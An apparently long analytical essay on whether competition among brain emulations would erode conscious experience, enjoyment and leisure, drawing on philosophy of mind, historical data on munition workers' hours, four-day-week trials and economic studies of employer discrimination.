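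Klein adds that the fit is too complex and precise to be an accident. In every culture, breaking a limb hurts more than pulling out a hair, and thirst, a sprained ankle and a lack of salt each produce a distinct discomfort. James did consider the fear of heights a by-product, because it varies greatly between people and often does more harm than good.

The precision with which feelings match injuries may not by itself show that selection shaped the feelings. Natural selection could have produced brain states that register injuries in fine detail, and feelings could follow those states by some simple rule. An epiphenomenalist would then need to explain only that rule, including why serious damage goes with strong pain rather than strong pleasure.

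### Whether causal power explains the fit

William Robinson and Joseph Corabi ask whether James's own explanation does any better, since it works only if pain makes animals avoid things. If pain instead made them approach things and pleasure made them retreat, natural selection would favor animals that felt pleasure when they burned themselves, because those animals would pull away. They would behave exactly as real animals do but have the opposite feelings.

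Robinson (2014), in *James's Evolutionary Argument*, thinks a similar problem arises for physicalism about feelings, the view that feelings are physical processes in the brain. Scientists might discover that pleasure is a certain kind of neural activity. But as far as anyone could tell beforehand, that activity could have turned out to be pain and still had all the same effects on behavior.

Suppose for simplicity that burning must feel either good or bad, and that the two are equally likely in advance. If feelings do not affect behavior, there is an even chance that the process behind avoiding fire feels bad. If feelings do affect behavior, but nobody can say in advance which feeling has which effect, there is also an even chance that pain causes avoidance. The fact that burning hurts is therefore equally likely on both views, so it does not favor either.

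Corabi (2014) concludes in *The Misuse and Failure of the Evolutionary Argument* that this kind of criticism decisively refutes such arguments. He wants to compare specific injuries with specific feelings, but Robinson thinks James needs only the general pattern that harmful things tend to feel bad. Robinson does not think the argument forces anyone to give up epiphenomenalism, but he calls it formidable because epiphenomenalists must either explain the pattern or show that their rivals cannot.

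Mørch tries to save the argument by adding the assumption that pain makes people try to avoid it purely because of how it feels. She imagines a woman who has never been able to feel pain and knows almost nothing about it. After being cured, the woman steps on a nail. Mørch thinks the woman would know from that single experience that anybody who felt pain would try to make it stop unless they had some other motive. If so, pain could not have attracted animals to fire, and the fit between pain and harm is almost certain to evolve. In the simplified case, someone who first gave this view and epiphenomenalism equal odds should now favor Mørch's view by two to one.

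Mørch's argument relies on what people find conceivable, which may reveal only how strongly they associate pain with avoidance. She replies that people can imagine exceptions to other strong expectations, such as that objects do not affect each other at a distance. This gives her argument some support, but most current views of the mind do not include the power she describes.

Even if James or Mørch is right about animals, engineers might find another way to get the same behavior. Jackson notes in passing that polar bears had no access to modern insulation. A polar bear's coat had to be heavy to be warm, but a person can now buy a light jacket that is just as warm. Similarly, even if feelings were the best way to guide an animal's brain, they may not be the best way to guide a machine.

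### Whether a copy keeps its experience

This matters to ems only if a brain running as software can have experiences. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) argues that a system's experiences depend on its functional organization, meaning its parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which each part's state depends on the other parts and on outside inputs. He thinks two systems have the same experiences, whatever they are made of, if they are in corresponding states and have the same organization in enough detail to determine all their behavior.

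He asks the reader to suppose that this is false, and that a silicon duplicate of his brain would feel nothing. Surgeons could then replace his neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did. His behavior would never change, but by the end all his experience would be gone. It would have either vanished suddenly at some point or faded.

If experience vanishes suddenly as silicon chips replace neurons, replacing one neuron can switch off a field of vivid experience. Chalmers finds this very implausible, because nothing else in nature depends so abruptly on such small changes. If experience fades instead, a person partway through the replacement, whom Chalmers calls Joe, might watch a basketball game and see pale pink uniforms but sincerely say that they are bright red. He complains about the noise although he hears only a distant rumble. Joe is rational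 and conscious, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he experiences and can never notice it. Chalmers finds this implausible too, so he concludes that the silicon duplicate probably has the same experience as the original.

Chalmers does not regard this as proof, and philosophers have challenged several parts of it. *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia* (2024) warns against assuming that abrupt changes must have abrupt causes. The important feature of a system is often the stable state it settles into, and a small change can move it from one such state to another, as when a slight extra push flips a light switch. Chalmers had anticipated a similar objection, and replied that these sensitive systems still have intermediate states, which would bring back the problem of fading.

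A more serious objection, developed in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen 2025), is that there may be no faded experience for Joe to be wrong about. Suppose that seeing the game vividly is a particular pattern of activity across a whole brain, and that only neurons can make up a brain. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it gradually becomes unclear whether the thing producing it still counts as a brain. Halfway through, there is no definite answer to whether Joe has the original vivid experience, but he definitely has no other, such as a faded one in which he sees pale pink.

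In Mogensen's reply, gradually replacing a brain's neurons with silicon is like replacing a wooden ship's planks with steel. At some stage nobody can say whether the ship is still wooden, and there could likewise be a stage at which nobody can say whether the brain is conscious, without its experience ever becoming faint. The reply depends on two disputed assumptions, that consciousness has vague boundaries and that each experience belongs to a pattern across the whole brain. If both are true, Chalmers's argument fails, but this would not show that the silicon duplicate feels nothing.

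It may also be physically impossible to remove conscious experience from a mind and leave the rest unchanged. In *Consciousness and Competition*, a November 2025 ForeCast interview, Carlsmith points out that the parts of a brain have come to depend on each other's detailed properties. He doubts, for example, that anyone could replace the molecule that supplies its cells with energy without changing anything else. He does not conclude that only biological systems can be conscious, and he finds the arguments for that view very weak. But he takes seriously the objection that a simulated brain might not be conscious, just as a simulated rainstorm makes nobody wet.

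That objection applies more directly to an em than to Chalmers's silicon brain, which has a separate chip for every neuron. An em might be a program sharing an ordinary processor with other programs. Chalmers's principle covers it only if the running program has the brain's pattern of causes and effects, not just a description of it. Zanichelli and colleagues require an emulation to have this pattern.

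### Copying minds and redesigning them

If Chalmers is right about ems, selection could not remove experience as long as ems were copied unchanged. Some lines would grow faster than others, but every worker would still have the kind of experience the original person had. In the covariance equation, *z* would now measure whether a line has conscious experience. Since *z* would be the same for every line, its covariance with growth would be zero.

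If he is wrong and ems feel nothing, experience would be lost when engineers first turned brains into software, and competition among ems would have none left to remove. But competition between ems and biological people could still remove experience from the workforce, because ems are cheaper to copy and would replace the people who have it.

Redesign is different because it creates variation. Suppose one process in an emulated brain is necessary for experience and also helps the em choose between conflicting aims. A worker without the process costs 80 to run and sells output worth 100, while a worker with it costs 82 and sells output worth 105. If both kinds start in equal numbers, the conscious workers outnumber the others by about 11 to 1 after 100 rounds.

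Suppose engineers invent a substitute that helps just as much, costs 1 instead of 2, and involves no experience. If the new line starts with one worker for every million conscious ones, it catches up after about 1,126 rounds, or roughly three years if a round lasts a day. If the substitute cost 3, the conscious line would keep growing faster. The conscious process is equally useful in both cases, so its usefulness does not guarantee that experience survives.

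This could happen without anyone wanting it or even noticing it. The engineers would see that the new workers were cheaper and gave the same answers, including that they were conscious. Chalmers's argument would not rule this out, because it applies only to minds with the same internal organization, and the new workers would be organized differently. Jackson's inference from behavior to feeling would also be weaker, because a different process would produce the behavior.

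Splitting minds into modules, as the outsourcing uploads do in Bostrom's scenario, would change them much more. Bostrom warns that recombining modules or adding new abilities could have unpredicted effects, which checking copies for errors would not prevent.

How often cheaper designs would lack experience depends on what experience requires. Mogensen cites evidence that conscious experience in people involves synchronized activity, which joins distant groups of neurons so that they represent the same thing. If any system that shares information in this way is conscious, and complicated work requires such sharing, experience might survive many redesigns. But if experience also requires living neurons, as in the biological theory Mogensen uses to answer Chalmers, even an exact silicon copy of a brain would lack it.

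Carlsmith is pessimistic about very long competition. In the interview, he says so much effort would go into winning that anything that did not help would disappear, possibly including consciousness. He expects the winners to be extremely intelligent and to understand the universe very well, but says they might not be conscious.

Carlsmith also says that the most powerful systems would probably be neutral about joy, consciousness and other things that are not power. A ruthless competitor that is neutral about experience has no reason to remove it if the most efficient way of doing the work produces it anyway. But if experience requires extra resources, recognizing its value may not be enough to preserve it. He argues that even minds able to recognize what is good could lose the motivation to act on it, if a weaker motivation gave them an advantage and selection continued long enough.

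### Misery and enjoyment at equal output

Whether ems have experiences and whether those experiences are pleasant are separate questions. Chalmers's principle implies that exact duplicates feel the same, so an em that enjoys its work and one that hates it must differ somewhere in their processing. That difference might still not affect their work or running costs.

Suppose an em works whenever working feels better than stopping. An enthusiastic em might rate working at 5 and idleness at 0. An anxious one might rate working at −5 and idleness at −10, because it dreads falling behind. Each gains 5 by working, so both might work equally hard. Selection for effort would favor a large difference between how working and idleness feel, without favoring enthusiasm over dread.

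James's observation that harmful things usually hurt does not show that productive work will be pleasant. Pain and pleasure evolved to guide animals toward survival, and fear guides them as effectively as appetite. An unaltered em would keep the human connection between feelings and behavior, but someone who redesigned its motives might not know whether the new ones felt like eagerness, dread, or nothing at all.

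In practice, the anxious em and the enthusiastic em would probably not work equally well at everything. Dread might help a proofreader catch mistakes but keep a designer from trying anything new. If misery reduced an em's output by 1 percent without changing its cost, an otherwise equal contented line would lead its line by about 2.7 to 1 after 100 rounds and 23,000 to 1 after 1,000. If misery raised output by 1 percent, the miserable line would lead by about 2.7 to 1 after 100 rounds and 21,000 to 1 after 1,000.

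Competition might make some experiences better. Tiredness, for example, is unpleasant and interrupts work. An em has no muscles to rest, so if engineers could remove its tiredness without harming its judgment, it would feel better and earn more. Engineers would have less reason to remove a discomfort that kept the em alert.

Misery could also affect how willingly an em makes copies of itself. Hanson's contract lawyer agreed to each copy only if she expected its life to be worth living. If ems can refuse to be copied, a line of copies that expects to be miserable will grow more slowly, even if its members do excellent work. This protects ems only if they predict their feelings accurately and care about them. Selection would also favor ems that were too optimistic about their copies' lives, or that thought their own happiness was unimportant. If owners decide instead, an em's expectation of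 misery does not slow its copying unless it affects the work or somebody objects.

If misery and enjoyment were equal in output, cost and copying, even a slight preference among customers could determine which prevailed. If customers paid 0.1 percent more for work by contented ems, the contented line would outnumber the miserable one by about 2.7 to 1 after 1,000 rounds and by nearly 22,000 to 1 after 10,000. But customers would have to know which ems were contented, and the premium would also reward any em that had learned to seem contented.

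## Evidence on leisure, rest and productivity

Leisure is easier to study than enjoyment or misery because researchers can count the hours people work and the things they produce. An hour off also leaves a person with one less hour of work to sell. But competition's effect on leisure depends on why people take time off.

Tired workers are slow and make mistakes, so even an employer who cares only about profit will pay for rest if it adds more to later output than it costs. Leisure, in the strict sense, is any further time off that a worker wants. It reduces output without any later gain, so a line of ems that takes more of it grows more slowly.

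An em can enjoy its work without taking time off. Enjoying the work may even help it compete, because someone who likes drafting contracts will accept longer hours or lower pay than someone who finds it dull. An em that disliked the work but had no interest in doing anything else would be just as cheap to employ.

### Hanson's twelve-hour day

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) predicts that ems would be workaholics, working perhaps 12 hours per subjective day (a day as the em experiences it, regardless of hardware speed). They would spend their free time in very beautiful and comfortable virtual worlds.

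His reason is selection. He expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans, each consisting of all the copies of one person, so employers would need to find only about a thousand people who were superb at their jobs and content to do little else. He compares ems with today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medalists. Alexander concludes in *Book Review* (2016) that ems without leisure would mostly be copies of people who like working hard and don't miss it.

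High earners today tend to work long hours, but many want more time off. Kanebridge News' *High-Earning Men Are Cutting Back on Their Working Hours* describes research on top-earning American men, who cut their week by 1.5 hours, or 3 percent, over three years. They still worked more than average, and the younger workaholics among them often cut back by choice. Fortune (2024) reports that hours fell most among the best-paid quarter of workers, and that some people had used large raises to earn the same salary in less time. A typical high earner would therefore make a less devoted em than Hanson imagines, although his argument depends only on the exceptions. Long hours among high earners also don't show that love of work makes people more productive, because working longer raises earnings by itself.

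Hanson has also looked for clues about what people give up when they are busy. In the 2010 American Time Use Survey, people spent nearly as long eating and grooming on weekdays as at weekends, but only half as long socializing and about a third as long on arts and entertainment. Bostrom fears that competition would eliminate socializing, arts and entertainment.

Low wages may have less effect on working hours than Hanson suggests. *How Much Does the World Work?* (Gethin and Saez, 2026) found no evidence that people of prime working age work less as countries develop. Hours depended on social choices, including regulations and income support. An em government could likewise limit hours, but an em whose wage barely covered its hardware could not choose to work less without help.

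The further an em's wage exceeds subsistence, the more leisure it could take. The *Book review* on the Bayesian Investor blog asks whether Hanson means wages 50 percent or 1 percent above subsistence. In a reply, someone who appears to be Hanson guesses that 10 percent is typical. If pay is proportional to hours, an em working 12 hours a day at that wage could take about 65 minutes more off and still earn subsistence, compared with four hours at 50 percent and seven minutes at 1 percent. An em that took all of this time off would have nothing left to invest in copies.

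### Munition workers in the First World War

In 1914 the British government suspended limits on working hours in factories making war supplies, and weeks of 70 to 90 hours became common. The next year it set up a committee on munition workers' health, whose investigators collected records of hours and output. Pencavel reanalyzed these records in *The Productivity of Working Hours* (2014).

His main data consist of 122 weekly observations of four groups at a large factory: 100 women shaping the bodies of fuzes, 40 women cutting screw threads, 56 men doing heavy work on fuze bodies, and 15 youths boring caps. Their weeks ranged from 24 to 72.5 hours of work, excluding meals and interruptions. Most munition workers earned a fixed sum per piece, so the wage records measured output. The workers did not know researchers would study them.

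Pencavel fitted a curve with two parts that join smoothly at 49 hours. He let each group have its own level of output but assumed extra hours had the same effect on every group. Below 49 hours, output was proportional to hours. Above 49, each extra hour added less than the one before, and output peaked at about 63 hours. People who worked 70 hours produced about as much as people who worked 56.

Pencavel also found that a week with Sunday work produced about 10 percent less than an equally long week with Sunday off. He says that 48 hours over six days produced slightly more than 70 hours over seven, but the coefficients in his table put output about 10 percent higher in the 70-hour week. His later paper, *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours* (2016), argues that a long week also harms the next week's work by leaving too little time to recover.

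The exact threshold is uncertain. Pencavel has few observations, and people may have pushed through fatigue because of the war. The output figures exclude anyone too ill to work, which may hide some of the damage from long hours. The threshold also varies between jobs. In a separate set of 43 women doing some of the heaviest work in shell-making, output stayed roughly proportional to hours from 25 to 63.

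### How much rest a profit-seeker would allow

Pencavel's estimates make it possible to work out how much rest a pure profit-seeker would grant. Let *H* be weekly hours and measure output in fresh hours, meaning the amount a worker produces in an hour when the week is shorter than 49 hours. Above 49 hours, weekly output is then approximately

H − 0.036 × (H − 49)².

Suppose an owner pays the same to run an em all week whether it is working or resting. The owner then wants as much output per week as possible, so the em works 63 hours and has 105 hours off. If it sleeps eight hours a night, it has seven waking hours a day to itself. If we allow for the effect of Sunday work, the most productive week is about 68 hours over six days, which still leaves 100 hours off.

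An employer who pays by the hour would set a shorter week, because the last few hours produce very little. If each hour costs 80 percent of what a fresh worker produces in an hour, the most profitable week is about 52 hours.

The table compares lines of ems that work different hours but have the same running costs and reinvest everything. Each round lasts a week.

| Hours per week | Output in fresh hours | Lead of the 63-hour line after 100 rounds |
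|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40.0 | 380 trillion to 1 |
| 49 | 49.0 | 580,000 to 1 |
| 56 | 54.2 | 22.5 to 1 |
| 60 | 55.6 | 1.7 to 1 |
| 63 | 56.0 | equal |
| 70 | 54.1 | 27 to 1 |

A line of ems that prefers a 60-hour week shrinks very slowly as a share of the total, while a line that insists on 40 hours soon becomes a negligible share. Competition also selects against ems that love their jobs so much that they work 70 hours.

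Hanson's 12-hour day would come to 84 hours a week without days off. If the curve continued that far, a worker would produce no more in 84 hours than in 40. But nobody in Pencavel's data worked more than 72.5 hours, and ems might need less rest than the munition workers, who had physically tiring jobs and homes to travel to and look after. With one day off a week, ems would work 72 hours, and their output would be only about 5 percent below the curve's peak.

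Competition did not quickly lead employers to the most profitable hours. In 1893 William Mather cut the week at the Salford Iron Works from 53 hours to 48 and judged the change a success, but most private employers found reasons to doubt him. The economist John Hicks thought it had probably never occurred to most employers that they could shorten hours without losing output. An owner of ems (brain emulations) could find the most profitable hours much faster by putting copies of the same em on different schedules.

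### The four-day week

Most office workers today work fewer than 49 hours a week, the range in which the munition workers' output was proportional to their hours. If the same is true of office work, dropping one day in five would reduce output by a fifth, and people would have to produce 25 percent more per hour to make up the loss.

*Work Time Reduction via a 4-Day Workweek Finds Improvements in Workers' Well-Being* (Fan, Schor and colleagues, 2025) reports on a six-month trial with 2,896 employees at 141 organizations in Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the UK and the US. According to PsyPost, the organizations agreed to give employees full pay for 80 percent of their usual hours, and prepared by cutting low-value tasks such as unnecessary meetings.

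The Jerusalem Post reports that during the four-day week trial, average burnout fell from 2.83 to 2.38 on a scale of 1 to 5, and job satisfaction rose from 7.07 to 7.59 on a scale of 0 to 10. Employees also reported better mental and physical health. The comparison group came from 12 companies that had been interested in the trial but did not join it. Soon's *What Did the Four-Day Week Trials Actually Measure?* says that burnout barely changed among the 285 employees in that group. It also says that the organizations in the trial had volunteered, and that the researchers think they probably overestimated the benefits.

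All these results come from employee surveys, and none measures what the organizations produced. In Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review File*, a reviewer of an earlier version asked whether some companies had hired extra staff. The reviewer also doubted that "working smarter" could make up for losing as much as eight hours a week.

Even if output held up, the reorganization might be the reason. A competitor could cancel the same meetings and keep its staff working on the fifth day. The trial is good evidence that many people feel better with more time off, but it gives little reason to expect that competition will lead employers to offer it.

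### Whether play is useful

Hanson expects play to persist because he thinks it is useful. He argues that animals would not have played for 100 million years if play did them no good. Farmers played too, and he doubts that religions everywhere protected farmers' leisure by accident.

Some of his readers replied that play is mainly a way of learning. Young animals play much more than adults, and an em copied from a skilled adult already knows its job. They also pointed out that a tiger gains little by hunting all day when there is only enough prey for one meal, whereas an em could sell its extra hours of work.

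Learning does not seem to explain all adult play. Pellis reports in *The (Neuro)science Behind Play* that rats, dogs and more than half of primate species keep playing as adults. He suggests that play may relieve stress and help maintain friendships and skills. The Observatory's *What Does Play Tell Us About Human Evolution?* adds that bonobos play throughout their lives, whereas chimpanzees become less tolerant of play with age. But CARTA's *Adult Play* raises the possibility that primates play largely because their common ancestor did, in which case adults could keep playing even if play were no longer useful to them.

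If play helps adults get along, a team of ems (brain emulations) that worked together for years might be more productive with some play, and Bostrom's world of nonstop drudgery would be inefficient. Competition would protect play only to the extent that it raised net output, and only for ems that lasted long enough to benefit. Hanson thinks ems might become less inclined toward art, sex or parenting, but he doubts they would lose any major human capacity completely.

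### Restarting from a rested copy

An owner who replaced tired ems with rested copies, as Bostrom suggests, would not have to give them time to recover. Hanson thinks ems could afford to save copies of themselves every five subjective minutes.

Hanson uses "spur" for a copy of an em, or emulated human mind, that exists for a day's work or less. He expects spurs to do most of the work in an em economy, often in tasks of about an hour. In a passage that Alexander quotes, Hanson estimates that mental performance falls by 0.1 percent for each minute of work and recovers by 1 percent for each minute of rest, so a person needs to spend about a tenth of the workday on breaks. Someone who works for an hour and then rests for six minutes produces about 88 percent of what a worker who never tired would produce in those 66 minutes. A spur that works for an hour and then stops produces 97 percent of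 what that worker would produce in the hour.

Avoiding sleep and evenings off would save much more. An em that works 63 hours of a 168-hour week uses 2.7 hours of hardware time per hour of work, whereas a spur works the whole time it runs. Hanson likewise estimates that spurs would cut costs by a factor of two or three. A profit-seeker who allowed the continuous worker 105 hours off a week would still give a spur no time off.

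A taste for leisure might survive competition better than leisure itself. In Alexander's version of the shared holiday that Bostrom describes, a "trunk" em is always on vacation, and every morning its owner makes a thousand copies of it to do that day's work. The copies all love vacations, but only one em in 1,001 is on one. Running the trunk adds only 0.1 percent to costs, so after 100 rounds an otherwise identical line without vacations would lead by 1.1 to 1.

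The copies would also have to accept this arrangement. An em that wants some version of itself to have a vacation may be satisfied, but one that wants to take the vacation itself may work badly or refuse to be copied. Selection would favor ems that did not mind which copy got the time off.

Ems on long projects would still need rest, because they have to remember their earlier work. Alexander suggests running an em a thousand times faster during a week's vacation, so that it would be back at work in about ten minutes. The vacation would cost about as much as at normal speed, because the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed.

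Running an em slowly makes leisure much cheaper. Hanson told MIT IDE that ems who continue beyond a single task might have useful careers of about a subjective century and then retire to a slower speed. In Alexander's example, an em that costs $100 a year to run at normal speed has saved $10, which earns 1 percent a year. The interest would pay to run the em at a thousandth of normal speed indefinitely. The $10 is 0.1 percent of what it cost to run the em during its century of work. In retirement, the em would experience a week of leisure about every 19 years.

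## Evidence from firms on owners' costly tastes

Owners can have tastes that cost them money but leave each worker's output unchanged, such as a dislike of ems who love string quartets. Nobody can study owners of ems yet, but many human employers have paid more than they needed to because they did not want to hire women or members of some racial group. Economists have tried to find out whether competition stops employers from doing this.

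The theory comes from Gary Becker's *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957), which treats prejudice as a taste that people satisfy at a price. A prejudiced employer acts as if a worker from the group he dislikes costs more than her wage. If her wage is w, he makes his decisions as though it were

w(1 + d),

where d, the discrimination coefficient, measures the strength of his dislike. An unprejudiced employer has a d of zero.

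### A firm that hires only men

Suppose that men and women each produce goods worth 110 a day. Men earn 100, while women earn 90 because many employers avoid them. An owner with a d of 0.2 treats a woman as if she cost 108, so he hires men and makes a profit of 10 per worker. An unprejudiced owner hires women and makes 20. If each has ten workers, the two firms sell the same goods, but the prejudiced owner gives up 100 a day in profit.

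A weaker dislike does not reduce an owner's profit. An owner with a d of 0.05 treats a woman as if she cost 94.50, which is still less than a man costs, so he hires women and makes 20 per worker, like the unprejudiced owner. At these wages, the dislike affects hiring only if d is more than about 0.11. Competition cannot select against a dislike below that level, even though the owner would be happier with an all-male staff.

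The cost of the taste also depends on how many other employers share it. As unprejudiced firms grow, they compete for women and push up women's wages. If those wages rise to match men's, the prejudiced owner can hire only men without losing profit. Competition would then have closed the wage gap, but he would still have his taste and his all-male firm.

In Becker's original version, nearly every firm hires either only men or only women, which is not how most real workplaces look. Hellerstein, Neumark and Troske (1998), in *Market Forces and Sex Discrimination*, use a version by Kenneth Arrow in which the owner tries to maximize

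profit − k × (F ÷ M).

Here F and M are the numbers of women and men, and k is the strength of the owner's dislike. An additional man produces goods and also lowers the ratio of women to men. The owner therefore keeps hiring men even when another man would bring in less than his wage, and stops hiring women even when another woman would bring in more than hers. If firms differ only in their owners' prejudice, those with fewer women should make less profit.

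### How the owner can survive

The prejudiced owner can stay in business as long as he is satisfied with a profit of 10 per worker. Becker wrote that such a person must "either pay or forfeit income for this privilege." Other owners spend their profits on other pleasures. If the unprejudiced owner spends 11 per worker on a yacht and the prejudiced one spends nothing on himself, both firms can grow by 10 percent a round. Competition acts on the total that owners spend on their tastes, so a prejudiced owner can keep up if he spends less on other things.

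New firms could end this. A firm that hires women at 90 makes a profit at any price above 90. If enough of these firms enter to push the price down to 98, the prejudiced owner loses 2 a day on every man he employs. As Hellerstein and colleagues explain, Becker thought such entry would eliminate discrimination from a perfectly competitive market if enough potential employers lacked the taste. Where competition is weaker but new firms can still enter, a single unprejudiced employer is enough if its costs per unit don't rise as it grows.

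If no new firms can enter the market, an unprejudiced buyer might still buy the existing firm. With ten workers, it earns 100 a day under its prejudiced owner but would earn 200 under an unprejudiced one. A buyer could offer a price that gave the owner an income of 150 a day, and both would gain. The sale would end the firm's discrimination, but the seller would still be prejudiced and would have more money than before.

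Becker noted that a buyout might not work if the owner favors men rather than disliking women. Suppose he gets pleasure worth 12 a day from each man he employs. The firm is then worth 220 a day to him, which is more than the buyer could earn from it, so he will not sell. Falling prices might still drive him out of business.

Lenders can also limit an owner's freedom to indulge a taste. If each firm owes its lenders 12 a day per worker, the owner who hires men cannot pay them out of a profit of 10, while the owner who hires women makes 20 and has 8 left over. An owner who put up all the money himself has no lenders to pay, so he can accept the lower profit.

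Arrow expected that in the long run "only the least discriminatory firms survive." Economists have since suggested several reasons why discrimination might last longer, including the cost of finding and replacing workers and hiring through segregated social networks. Some employers may also use race as a rough guide to productivity. If the guide is accurate on average, using it may save them money, and competition would then not tend to eliminate the practice.

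### Profit and growth in American factories

Hellerstein and colleagues tested Becker's model on 3,089 American manufacturing plants. They matched workers' answers to the 1990 census with the plants' reports of sales and costs to calculate each plant's share of women workers and its approximate profit per dollar of sales. They used a plant's share of its industry's output to measure its market power, meaning its ability to keep prices above costs without losing customers to competitors.

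Among the quarter of plants with the largest market shares, a plant with ten more women per hundred workers made about 1.6 cents more profit per dollar of sales. The researchers found no clear relationship between the share of women and profit at the other plants. This fits Becker's model, in which only firms with some protection from competition can afford to discriminate.

The more profitable plants employed more women, who earned less than men everywhere. The pay gap at these plants was not unusually large. Employing more black or less-educated workers did not have the same effect on profit. Hellerstein and colleagues consider the effect of employing more women somewhat large, so plants with many women may also have had other advantages.

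The prejudiced owners did not seem to suffer for their lower profits. From 1990 to 1995, Hellerstein and colleagues followed 605 of the plants with large market shares. Shipments and employment did not grow significantly faster at the plants with more women. Plants with fewer women were slightly more likely to change owners, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

Five years may be too short to detect a slow process, and the estimates are imprecise. With the most detailed controls for industry, they are consistent with shipments growing anywhere from about 5 percentage points less to 4 points more over the five years at plants with ten more women per hundred workers. But a rough calculation suggests that the extra profit could have produced a larger difference. Plants in the full sample had an average of 47 cents of capital per dollar of shipments. If owners had spent the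 extra 1.6 cents a year on enlarging the plant, it could have grown about 3.4 percent faster each year, or 18 percent over five years.

The owners probably spent the extra profit or invested it elsewhere. A plant that already supplies much of its market also has less reason to expand, because it would have to cut its price to sell more. Market power can therefore protect a prejudiced owner even from more profitable competitors.

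### When competition increases

Another test of Becker's model is what happens when protected firms face more competition. Until the mid-1970s, regulations limited American banks' ability to enter new markets, and states gradually lifted these restrictions over the next 25 years. Black and Strahan (2001), in *The Division of Spoils*, found that men's wages in banking fell by about 12 percent after deregulation, while women's fell by only 3 percent. If women had earned 60 percent as much as men before deregulation, these changes would have raised that figure to about 66 percent.

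This suggests that protected banks had shared their extra profits mainly with men. Women gained relative to men, but both groups earned less than before. It is unclear from average wages how much of the change came from banks that changed their pay and how much from banks that lost business to others.

Imports can also increase competition, but they may affect women's pay for reasons unrelated to prejudice. *Competition and Discrimination* (1999) describes a way to separate those other influences from the effect of competition on discrimination. In an industry that was already competitive, owners should have had little room to discriminate, so any change in the pay gap there must have some other cause. Researchers can subtract that change from the change in industries that a few firms used to dominate.

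In *Importing Equality?*, Black and Brainerd (2004) applied this method to 63 American manufacturing industries between 1976 and 1993. They counted an industry as concentrated if its four largest firms had at least 40 percent of the market in 1977. They measured the pay gap as the difference between men's and women's wages after adjusting for education, age and race.

When imports rose by 10 percent of domestic shipments, the pay gap between men and women narrowed by about 3.9 percent in concentrated industries but widened by about 2.7 percent in competitive ones. Black and Brainerd suggest that the gap widened in competitive industries because imports hurt less skilled workers most, and women had less work experience on average. The estimate for concentrated industries is not statistically significant by itself, but the 6.6-point difference between the two kinds of industry is.

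The result held when Black and Brainerd allowed for falling union membership and the spread of computers, and in most of the other data they tried. It did not hold in one survey when they used 1994 as the final year, but it did in a larger survey for the same year. Concentrated industries that faced more imports also promoted more women to management. The pay gap between white and nonwhite men seemed to narrow in the same way, but that estimate was not statistically significant.

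Competition explains only a small part of the change in the pay gap between men and women. The gap in manufacturing narrowed by about 14 percent over the period, and increased imports in concentrated industries accounted for about 3.4 points of this. The estimates imply that this gain was more than canceled out, because imports in general widened the gap and concentrated industries that faced no new imports made less progress than competitive ones.

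### Which firms close

Wage gaps are only indirect evidence of selection. If competition selects against prejudice, prejudiced firms should also close sooner. In *Competition and Gender Prejudice*, Weber and Zulehner (2009) followed Austrian start-ups using records that link firms to their employees. They treated a low share of women relative to the industry average as a sign of prejudice. Firms that started with very few women closed about 18 months earlier than firms with a typical share. Firms with unusually many women lasted about as long as typical ones.

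A low share of women is an imperfect sign of prejudice, especially in a small firm. If 40 percent of suitable applicants were women, a firm that picked five applicants at random from this group would hire no women about 8 percent of the time. Such chance variation would make it harder to detect any disadvantage from prejudice, so it does not explain why these firms closed sooner. But their founders may have hired friends or used other methods that led to bad hiring in general, which could explain the earlier closures.

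Pager (2016), in *Are Firms That Discriminate More Likely to Go Out of Business?*, measured discrimination more directly. In 2004, Pager and other researchers sent teams of young men to apply in person for jobs at 170 New York businesses. Each team had a black, a white and a Latino applicant with matching résumés and similar appearance and manners. White applicants received a callback or job offer 31 percent of the time, Latino applicants 25 percent and black applicants 15 percent.

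Pager found 139 of these employers in a business database and checked whether they were still in business in 2010, after the financial crisis. Of the 33 that had treated the black applicant worse than the other applicants, 36 percent had closed, compared with 17 percent of the other 106 employers. Differences in size, sales and industry did not explain the gap.

These percentages correspond to 12 closures among the discriminating employers and 18 among the rest. If four of the 12 had stayed open, the failure rate among discriminators would have been 24 percent, too close to 17 percent to show much in a sample this small. Chance may also have affected which employers Pager counted as discriminators, since an employer may prefer one applicant to another for reasons unrelated to race.

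Pager does not conclude that discrimination caused the closures. Employers often say they hire on a "gut feeling," and people who hire this way may also invest poorly or manage their money badly. Prejudice might then be common among failing firms even if it cost them almost nothing, which would be another case of indirect selection.

### Changed hiring and unchanged tastes

Weber and Zulehner also found that strongly prejudiced firms that survived hired more women over time. Some of this increase may have been chance, because a firm that happened to start with no women could not end up with fewer. But competition may also have made some owners behave differently without driving them out of business.

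Becker's model, taken literally, does not predict this. If the price falls to 98, the owner with a d of 0.2 loses 2 on every man he employs, but he still treats a woman as if she cost 108, so he would rather close or sell the firm than hire women. Real owners may have debts to pay and no other way to earn a living. For them, an all-male staff can be a luxury they give up when money is short, like the ems in line D who could no longer afford their pleasures.

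In the covariance equation for selection, *z* can be either a firm's hiring practice or its owner's taste. When prejudiced firms close, the industry averages of both change because the owners leave too. When prejudiced owners start to hire women, only the average hiring practice changes. Black and Strahan measured wages, and Black and Brainerd measured wages and employment, so neither study can show whether any owner became less prejudiced.

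The difference matters if the pressure later eases. An owner who hired women only to avoid bankruptcy might go back to hiring men once he gained some market power, or once women's wages rose enough that hiring men cost little extra, while an owner who no longer minded hiring women would not. People may lose a prejudice after years of working with people they used to avoid, and their successors may never have had it. But an owner who was an em could restart from an old copy that still had the prejudice.

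### Tastes that customers pay for

Competition can select against owners' prejudices without selecting against customers'. Suppose customers will pay 110 for a haircut from a man but only 100 for an equally good one from a woman. If men are paid 100 per haircut and women 90, a salon makes 10 on either. An unprejudiced owner gains nothing by hiring more women, because their lower wages only make up for the lower price. Hellerstein and colleagues point out that in Becker's model customers' prejudices affect prices and wages equally, so profit doesn't change.

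If customers prefer to be served by men, a salon owner with no prejudice may pay women less, or employ only men if women's wages do not fall far enough. If he paid men and women equally, he would earn less than owners who went along with customers' preferences. Competition between salons also makes it cheaper for prejudiced customers to get what they want.

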